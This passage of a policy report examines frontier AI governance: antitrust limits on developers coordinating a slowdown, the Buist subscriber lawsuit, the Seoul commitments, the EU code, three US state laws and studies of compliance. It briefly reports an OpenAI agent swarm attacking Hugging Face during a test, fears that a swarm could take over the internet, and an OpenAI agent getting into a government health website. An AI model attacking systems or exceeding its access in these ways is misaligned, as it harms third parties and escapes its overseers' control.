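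Even if the body qualified under the Act, the companies would get little protection. The Act's definition of a standards organisation excludes the body's participants, and firms that took part and stood to benefit remain as liable as before. If a biased standard cost a small developer $10 million in sales, a qualifying body that had given notice would owe at most $10 million, but Halden, whose engineer steered the draft, could owe $30 million.

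An older part of the same legislation, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives participants some protection in joint ventures for research, testing and production. Developers that registered a joint project on capability assessments could also limit the damages they might owe. But that law generally does not cover agreements to restrict the members' other research. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight describes the protection for slowdown agreements as only partial and warns that a court could treat such agreements as restrictions on output.

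### The European conditions

European law reaches similar results under different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally falls outside that prohibition if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, firms are free to ignore the standard, and anyone can obtain it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

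The Forum meets the third condition, and probably the fourth for the guidance it publishes, but not the first. Missing the first does not make its work illegal, because the Commission would look at the actual effects. It can accept a smaller drafting group, for instance if this speeds up the work and other competitors can take part at the main stages. Even an agreement that restricts competition is lawful under Article 101(3) if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it. Developers could argue that safer models are such a benefit, but they would have to prove it and show that the companies could not have achieved the same safety separately.

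### Amodei's request for a waiver

Most of this was a specialist subject until 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

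Amodei proposed three steps rather than a halt to model training. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was legally difficult. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), his essay suggested that the US government mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. The government would not have to take part, but it would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair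 suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

This went further than Anthropic's earlier position. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company asking regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said two days after the essay that the company would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and said the three did not need a waiver to talk about it. Lehane was probably right about most conversations, since sharing test methods and threat information is fairly safe legally. But agreeing to limit how fast each company improves its models goes beyond talking, and Lehane's argument does not show that the companies could legally do that.

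Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, made a similar objection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

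### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. The Forum is not a defendant. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action for individual subscribers in the United States who have bought a paid plan since 12 September. The plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, but object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

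*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press coverage, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer, and that the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were the acceptance. They also treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If that argument succeeds, it could discourage companies from asking whether a safety agreement is lawful.

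The court would first have to decide whether there was an agreement. Companies may reach the same view independently, and a company can endorse an essay without promising to follow it. But the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that firms can form an unlawful agreement by knowingly joining a plan that one party has proposed to all of them, even if they never negotiate with each other directly. The answer may depend largely on what the companies did in the weeks when, according to Lehane, they were already working together.

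The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed subscribers, and they argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. But Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI had already paused some training and slowed development after the July incident, so the plaintiffs would need to separate the effect of any agreement from delays OpenAI chose on its own.

So far the reported disputes have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in October (*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That ruling did not settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

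### Exemption or guidance

Companies have less official guidance than they once did. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, welcomed the agencies' inquiry into new guidelines and asked the agencies to address AI safety specifically. The International Center for Law & Economics wants them to restore the old safe harbour for collaborations whose members together have no more than 20% of the market. That would do little for the leading AI developers, whose combined share is almost certainly much higher. The center also asks the agencies to confirm that open, nondiscriminatory safety standards get rule-of-reason treatment, which would help those developers more.

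In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber quotes the answers anonymously and does not count them, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is among experts.

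Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. That objection matters for frontier AI because many safeguards protect the public rather than the customer. A court could count a more reliable chatbot as a benefit to buyers, but might give no weight to a lower risk of someone else building a biological weapon.

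Guidance can reassure companies about the government's plans, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, a limit that the experts' published answers do not address. A favourable letter would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. Informal encouragement gives even less protection. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to meet regularly and develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it immune.

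Companies need a statute for reliable protection from antitrust claims. Congress could write a new one, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests modelling it on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The president may also be able to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The president would have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, and officials would have to oversee the companies' meetings, so this would involve the government more than the waiver Amodei described.

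In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. If Congress set such limits, each company would have to follow them and would not need an agreement with its rivals. The companies may also lobby for the law together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government for a law, even one they hope will hurt their rivals.

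## How the standards spread to other developers and into law

By the time California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, most of them after publicly pledging to do so. Published texts are good evidence of how far the idea has spread, but much weaker evidence of how companies behave or who influenced whom.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they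 chose those thresholds. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, described the Seoul commitments as a promise to make responsible scaling policies, and considered this about the best commitment possible short of adopting a specific policy. But Stein-Perlman observed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them. The Seoul text also let companies define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model.

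All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the pledge, as did ten other developers from six countries: Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three. By April 2025 the Forum had counted twelve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of them in 2025. The pledge's deadline was February 2025, so the pledge probably persuaded some companies to write a framework, or at least to finish it sooner.

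The twelve are the Forum's six members plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR still counted the same twelve in December 2025. Its online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that have published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. So every Forum member kept this part of the promise, compared with six of the other 14 signatories, and the pledge set no penalty for those that didn't.

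### Chinese and open-weight developers

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the 20 signatories, but both signed separate safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024.

The standard also fits open-weight developers poorly, because they publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and most safeguards in a framework work only while the developer controls the model. If Halden, the imaginary developer, published the weights of its model Petrel, anyone could try to remove the safeguards, and Halden could not recall the model.

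An open-weight developer has to rely mostly on its decision before release, because its mistakes are harder to undo afterward than those of other developers. Meta, which became known in AI for its open-weight models, says in its framework that it will stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. Mistral and the Chinese signatories also release open-weight models but have not published frameworks.

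### What the twelve frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. The table gives METR's counts separately for the Forum's members and the other developers.

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Other developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 6 | 5 |
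| Safeguards on deployed models | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 |
| Updates to the policy | 6 | 6 |

All twelve developers promise safeguards, accountability and updates, which a company can do in general terms without giving up much. The others most often leave out the parts that would constrain a particular decision. Only one of them, G42, commits to testing for a model's full capabilities, which means trying hard enough to get the model's best performance. Without this, the rest of a framework may never apply. If Halden's testers gave Petrel clumsy instructions and no software tools, Petrel could score below the threshold even though a determined user could get much more out of it.

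The Forum's members have 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the other developers have 36. The members' one missing element is Amazon's, on halting development. Because the Forum has entry requirements, the gap may reflect only which companies it admits, not its influence on them. G42 is not a member but has all nine elements.

METR's counts also don't measure how strict an element is. OpenAI says in its framework, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR counts both as having capability thresholds. It calls its comparison descriptive and does not recommend any of the policies.

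The frameworks also cover different dangers. Eleven of the twelve address biological or chemical weapons. Only half list AI that automates AI research, and Meta and G42 are among those that do not. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Nvidia includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies also differ in how often they test and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. Some would delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development.

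A comparison like METR's goes out of date quickly. It quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped a central guarantee about new releases. A developer could also copy all nine elements from a competitor without running any tests, so the table measures only what companies have been willing to put in writing.

### One provision in five texts

The if-then promise at the core of a responsible scaling policy appears in company policy, a public pledge, industry guidance, a European code and a California statute, but its wording and force vary.

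| Text | Threshold | If safeguards fall short | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Safety levels that Anthropic defines | Pause training or delay release | Damage to its reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risks "deemed intolerable" | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Damage to its reputation |
| Forum report, April 2025 | "capability thresholds" | "enhanced safeguards or development constraints" | Nothing |
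| EU code, July 2025 | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Do not proceed unless the risk is acceptable | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Whichever thresholds the developer uses | Whatever the developer's framework says | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The Seoul text kept the promise to stop but tied it to risks in general instead of capabilities. This gives a company that estimates its own risks more room to conclude that they are tolerable, even though the wording sounds more ambitious.

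In the introduction to its technical reports, the Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds that trigger "enhanced safeguards or development constraints". Because of the "or", a developer could meet this description without ever agreeing to stop development. The wording is probably looser because the Forum was summarising what frameworks typically contain, and its members' frameworks differ on this point.

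The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tightened the provision. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model". This prevents a developer from running out of thresholds. If Petrel had already passed every threshold in Halden's framework, Halden would have no point left at which it had promised to do more. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

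The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is worded more loosely than the code but binds developers more firmly than the Seoul pledge. A large developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" and how it applies mitigations. It must also review whether the mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require the thresholds to be measurable and never requires a developer to stop. But the developer must comply with the framework it has published.

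Suppose Halden's second team of specialists had also defeated Petrel's safeguards. If Halden's framework promised not to release a model that failed this test, releasing Petrel would break Californian law. If the framework promised only that a committee would consider the results, Halden could legally release Petrel once the committee had done so. Because breaking a strict promise would also break the law, a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. The existing promises were already vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

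Halden could also change its framework. California requires a developer to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. The public might therefore learn about a weaker rule only after Petrel had gone on sale, but no earlier American law guaranteed that they would learn about it at all.

### Who signed the European code

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Developers that do not sign must still meet those requirements and show this by other means. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

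Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

One of the Forum's six members refused the European version of the standard, so membership did not determine whether a company would accept it. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to write one for any model powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter. The public may still see little of that framework, because signatories give the full document to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing risk. California instead requires large developers to publish the framework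 itself, though they may redact trade secrets and security details.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws' heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The table is based on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

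| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

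All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so Halden would not have to tell the state about a theft of Petrel's weights that hurt nobody.

The laws bind large developers that never made a public pledge and prevent those that did from withdrawing it. The penalties are small, though. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company California classes as large, and far less for the leading developers. Any deterrent effect probably comes more from publicity and the risk of an investigation than from the fines.

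Audits were the most contested requirement in each state. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits of developers from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as heavy industry influence. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The amended act is modeled on California's law instead.

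Illinois kept its audit requirement. A developer may pay its auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. Halden would therefore pass the audit even if its framework set a weak threshold, as long as it followed that framework.

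Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology companies that lobbied against the Illinois bill, according to the NYU center. A reporter who covers the subject says in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that both companies helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts. Both companies had good reasons to cooperate. They already had frameworks, so the laws would cost them less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing, and one template would be better for them than 50 different state laws. These motives help explain why the final laws require so little that leading developers were not already doing, though they do not make the laws bad.

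Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the states have created a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the Illinois law an addition to "an emerging patchwork". For safety frameworks, "national standard" seems more accurate, since a developer could use much the same document in all three states.

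### When a law refers to industry practice

California's law requires a large developer to explain how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Illinois's law has a similar clause. Neither law gives the Forum a formal role, but its documents are an obvious place to look for an industry consensus. In its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Forum describes those thresholds as an industry consensus.

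The legal effect is modest for now. The Governor of California (2025) summarised the clause as requiring a company to describe how it "has incorporated" these standards, which is stronger than the law's wording. As written, the law would probably allow Halden to say that it had read the Forum's brief and disagreed. But Halden would have to say so in public, and a court could later ask why it had ignored what its competitors considered good practice.

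Following industry practice is also not a complete defence in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't either. A developer that met the Forum's guidance could still be held liable if the guidance was plainly inadequate.

The main argument for referring to industry practice is that it can change faster than a law. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises the law as hard to update. In Europe, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety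 rules for frontier AI*).

The main argument against giving the standards legal weight is that six companies could then change the legal standard they are judged by without asking anyone else. Offshore drilling is a warning, because weak industry standards there became weak regulations. A small developer might also have to justify departing from practices that only a company with thousands of employees can carry out.

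A government agency could reduce these problems by choosing which industry practices to adopt. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to start a formal standard-setting process that draws on industry commitments, and then to hold companies to the resulting standards. That would keep the companies' expertise while leaving the final decision to an agency that answers to the public. It would be slower, and the agency would need staff who could judge whether a threshold is good or just convenient for the companies. This still seems better than a clause that refers to an industry consensus without saying who decides whether one exists or is good enough.

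### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly do this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Developers would have to describe how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

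The bill has two main tiers. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover start-ups that spend heavily before they sell much, which fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. For those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an independent organisation licensed by the government would also assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

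The bill defines adequacy as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. That would at least put into law an answer to a question the Forum left open. But the probability of a catastrophe would be no easier to estimate, and a developer could claim enormous benefits for almost any model.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Technology companies want a uniform national rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate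 safeguards.

Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so any successor bill may look more like Trahan's revision than the original.

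### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would make safety requirements mandatory for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Companies would have to publish safety and security frameworks, manage serious risks, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

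The government has not published a draft law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said which companies the law would cover, what an independent evaluation would involve or how large the penalties would be. The announcement came with the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, which probably explains the emphasis on reporting. The plan also includes the published framework that companies invented three years earlier.

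### Who influenced whom

The American laws give the clearest evidence of copying because they share unusual details. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same two numbers, which four sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently.

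California's law also acknowledges that major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but states that not all of them were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. This shows that the industry influenced the law, but not that the Forum specifically did, since the Forum did not write the first frameworks.

Laws have influenced companies in return. In version 3.0 of its framework, published two months after the EU code, Google DeepMind promises an early update if it has reason to believe that "the adequacy of the Framework or our adherence to it has been materially undermined". The code uses almost the same words. Google also says that its reviews will draw on "information shared through industry forums", one of the few references to such bodies as a source in a developer's framework.

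Imitation between companies is harder to establish. G42 says it will keep comparing its practices with industry standards, so it has at least read what others do. G42's biological threshold concerns helping someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, and Magic's concerns a non-expert producing a pandemic agent. Both resemble the threshold in the Forum's May 2025 brief, but G42 and Magic published theirs first, so on this point the Forum described a consensus that already extended beyond its members.

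Customers seem to have had less influence, or at least the texts show less of it. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, presents its framework as a way to help them build secure products. The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but METR found no capability thresholds in it. This is roughly what one would expect of a framework written for business customers, because a bank worries more about insecure code in its own systems than about a stranger using the same model to make a weapon. Customer demand may therefore lead more developers to publish frameworks, but not to include the parts that protect everyone else.

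Similar wording can also come from a shared adviser. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A phrase that appears in both a company's framework and the European code may have passed from the company to the regulator, from the regulator to the company, or from METR to both.

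## Studies of whether developers keep their commitments

Three groups of researchers have tried to measure how good AI developers' promises are and whether companies keep them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had done what they told the US government they would do. Stelling and colleagues graded the promises themselves, comparing twelve safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers both questions and others in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

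| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% | 37 indicators, grouped into six graded domains |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | Framework texts only | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
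| Raters | Two of the authors | Four researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
| Weakest area | Security of model weights | Risk analysis and evaluation | Existential safety |

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They also agreed to publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

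Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 indicators and gave a company a point only if its own publications, not journalism or leaks, showed that it met the indicator. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the points. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed and settled each disagreement.

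Anthropic's result for protecting model weights shows how a score comes about. The commitment has three indicators:

- Does the company describe cybersecurity practices for its weights? Yes. Anthropic had described controls that require two people to approve access, among other measures.
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? Yes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions one.
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? No. The policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically mention access to weights.

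Two points out of three give a score of 67% for this commitment. Anthropic got 24 of the 30 points overall, or 80%. That is the share of indicators for which the raters found enough public evidence, not the share of promises Anthropic kept. All indicators count equally. Public reporting has seven and rewards for finding flaws have only two, so a company can gain many more points by documenting its models well than by paying people to find their flaws.

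Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic four points by default for marking audio and images, which its models did not produce. Without those points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Marking was the highest-scoring area across all the companies, at 92%, partly because of default points. The eight companies whose models did produce audio or images still averaged 84%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* summarises what appears to be the same ranking in one sentence, without mentioning the default points.

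The companies scored 53% on average. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results table, apparently because Palantir gets zero in one version and full marks in the other. Some of the zeros matter little, because companies such as Salesforce mostly build on other firms' models, and Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment made little sense for such companies. Meta also got zero. It had publicly released the weights of its best-known models, but it presumably still had unreleased ones to protect.

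Vague wording also made the commitments harder to assess. Companies promised to work on "protecting children", for example, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A promise this vague is hard to score any other way, but a point for it is weak evidence that children are safer.

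### Frameworks compared with other industries

A company can keep a worthless promise. Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, promises only to give each new model a biology quiz and publish the result, and does so every time. A rival promises not to release a model until outside specialists have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, and to publish their report within a month. The specialists fail, but the rival publishes the report two weeks late. Most people would still feel safer with the rival, even though it broke its promise and Halden did not.

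Stelling and colleagues would score the rival higher, because they assess what a framework promises rather than what the company does. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Their criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it addresses in part, 50% for decent but incomplete information, and 90% or 100% for something close to exemplary.

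G42, for instance, scored 90% on outside audits because it promised a yearly external check on whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% because it promised a review about once a year but limited it to procedure. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning that it might involve outside experts. The raters combined such scores into a weighted average for each area. Anthropic's four averages were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, and its overall score of 34% is their mean.

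The median company scored 18%. Some of the largest gaps concern things that other dangerous industries treat as basic:

- No company states how likely a severe harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no maximum probability.
- Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that they had not already listed.
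- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.
- All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Nuclear and aviation companies had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. For governance, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve their governance provisions a great deal by adopting what others have already written. For risk analysis, it would score only 39%, which suggests that the industry may not yet know how to do some of what the criteria require.

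Frontier Model Forum members' governance scores range from 12% (Google DeepMind) to 49% (Anthropic), though an industry body should be good at helping its members copy each other's best provisions. Either the Forum has not tried very hard to spread those provisions, or some members did not want them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey about matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblower protections. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The institute then gave the evidence to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Robert Trager at Oxford and Yi Zeng at Renmin University in Beijing.

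Each expert graded the companies in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic averaged 2.66, which is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

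The existential safety domain covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in it, and six of the nine failed. The experts gave higher grades for information sharing, including a B+ for Anthropic.

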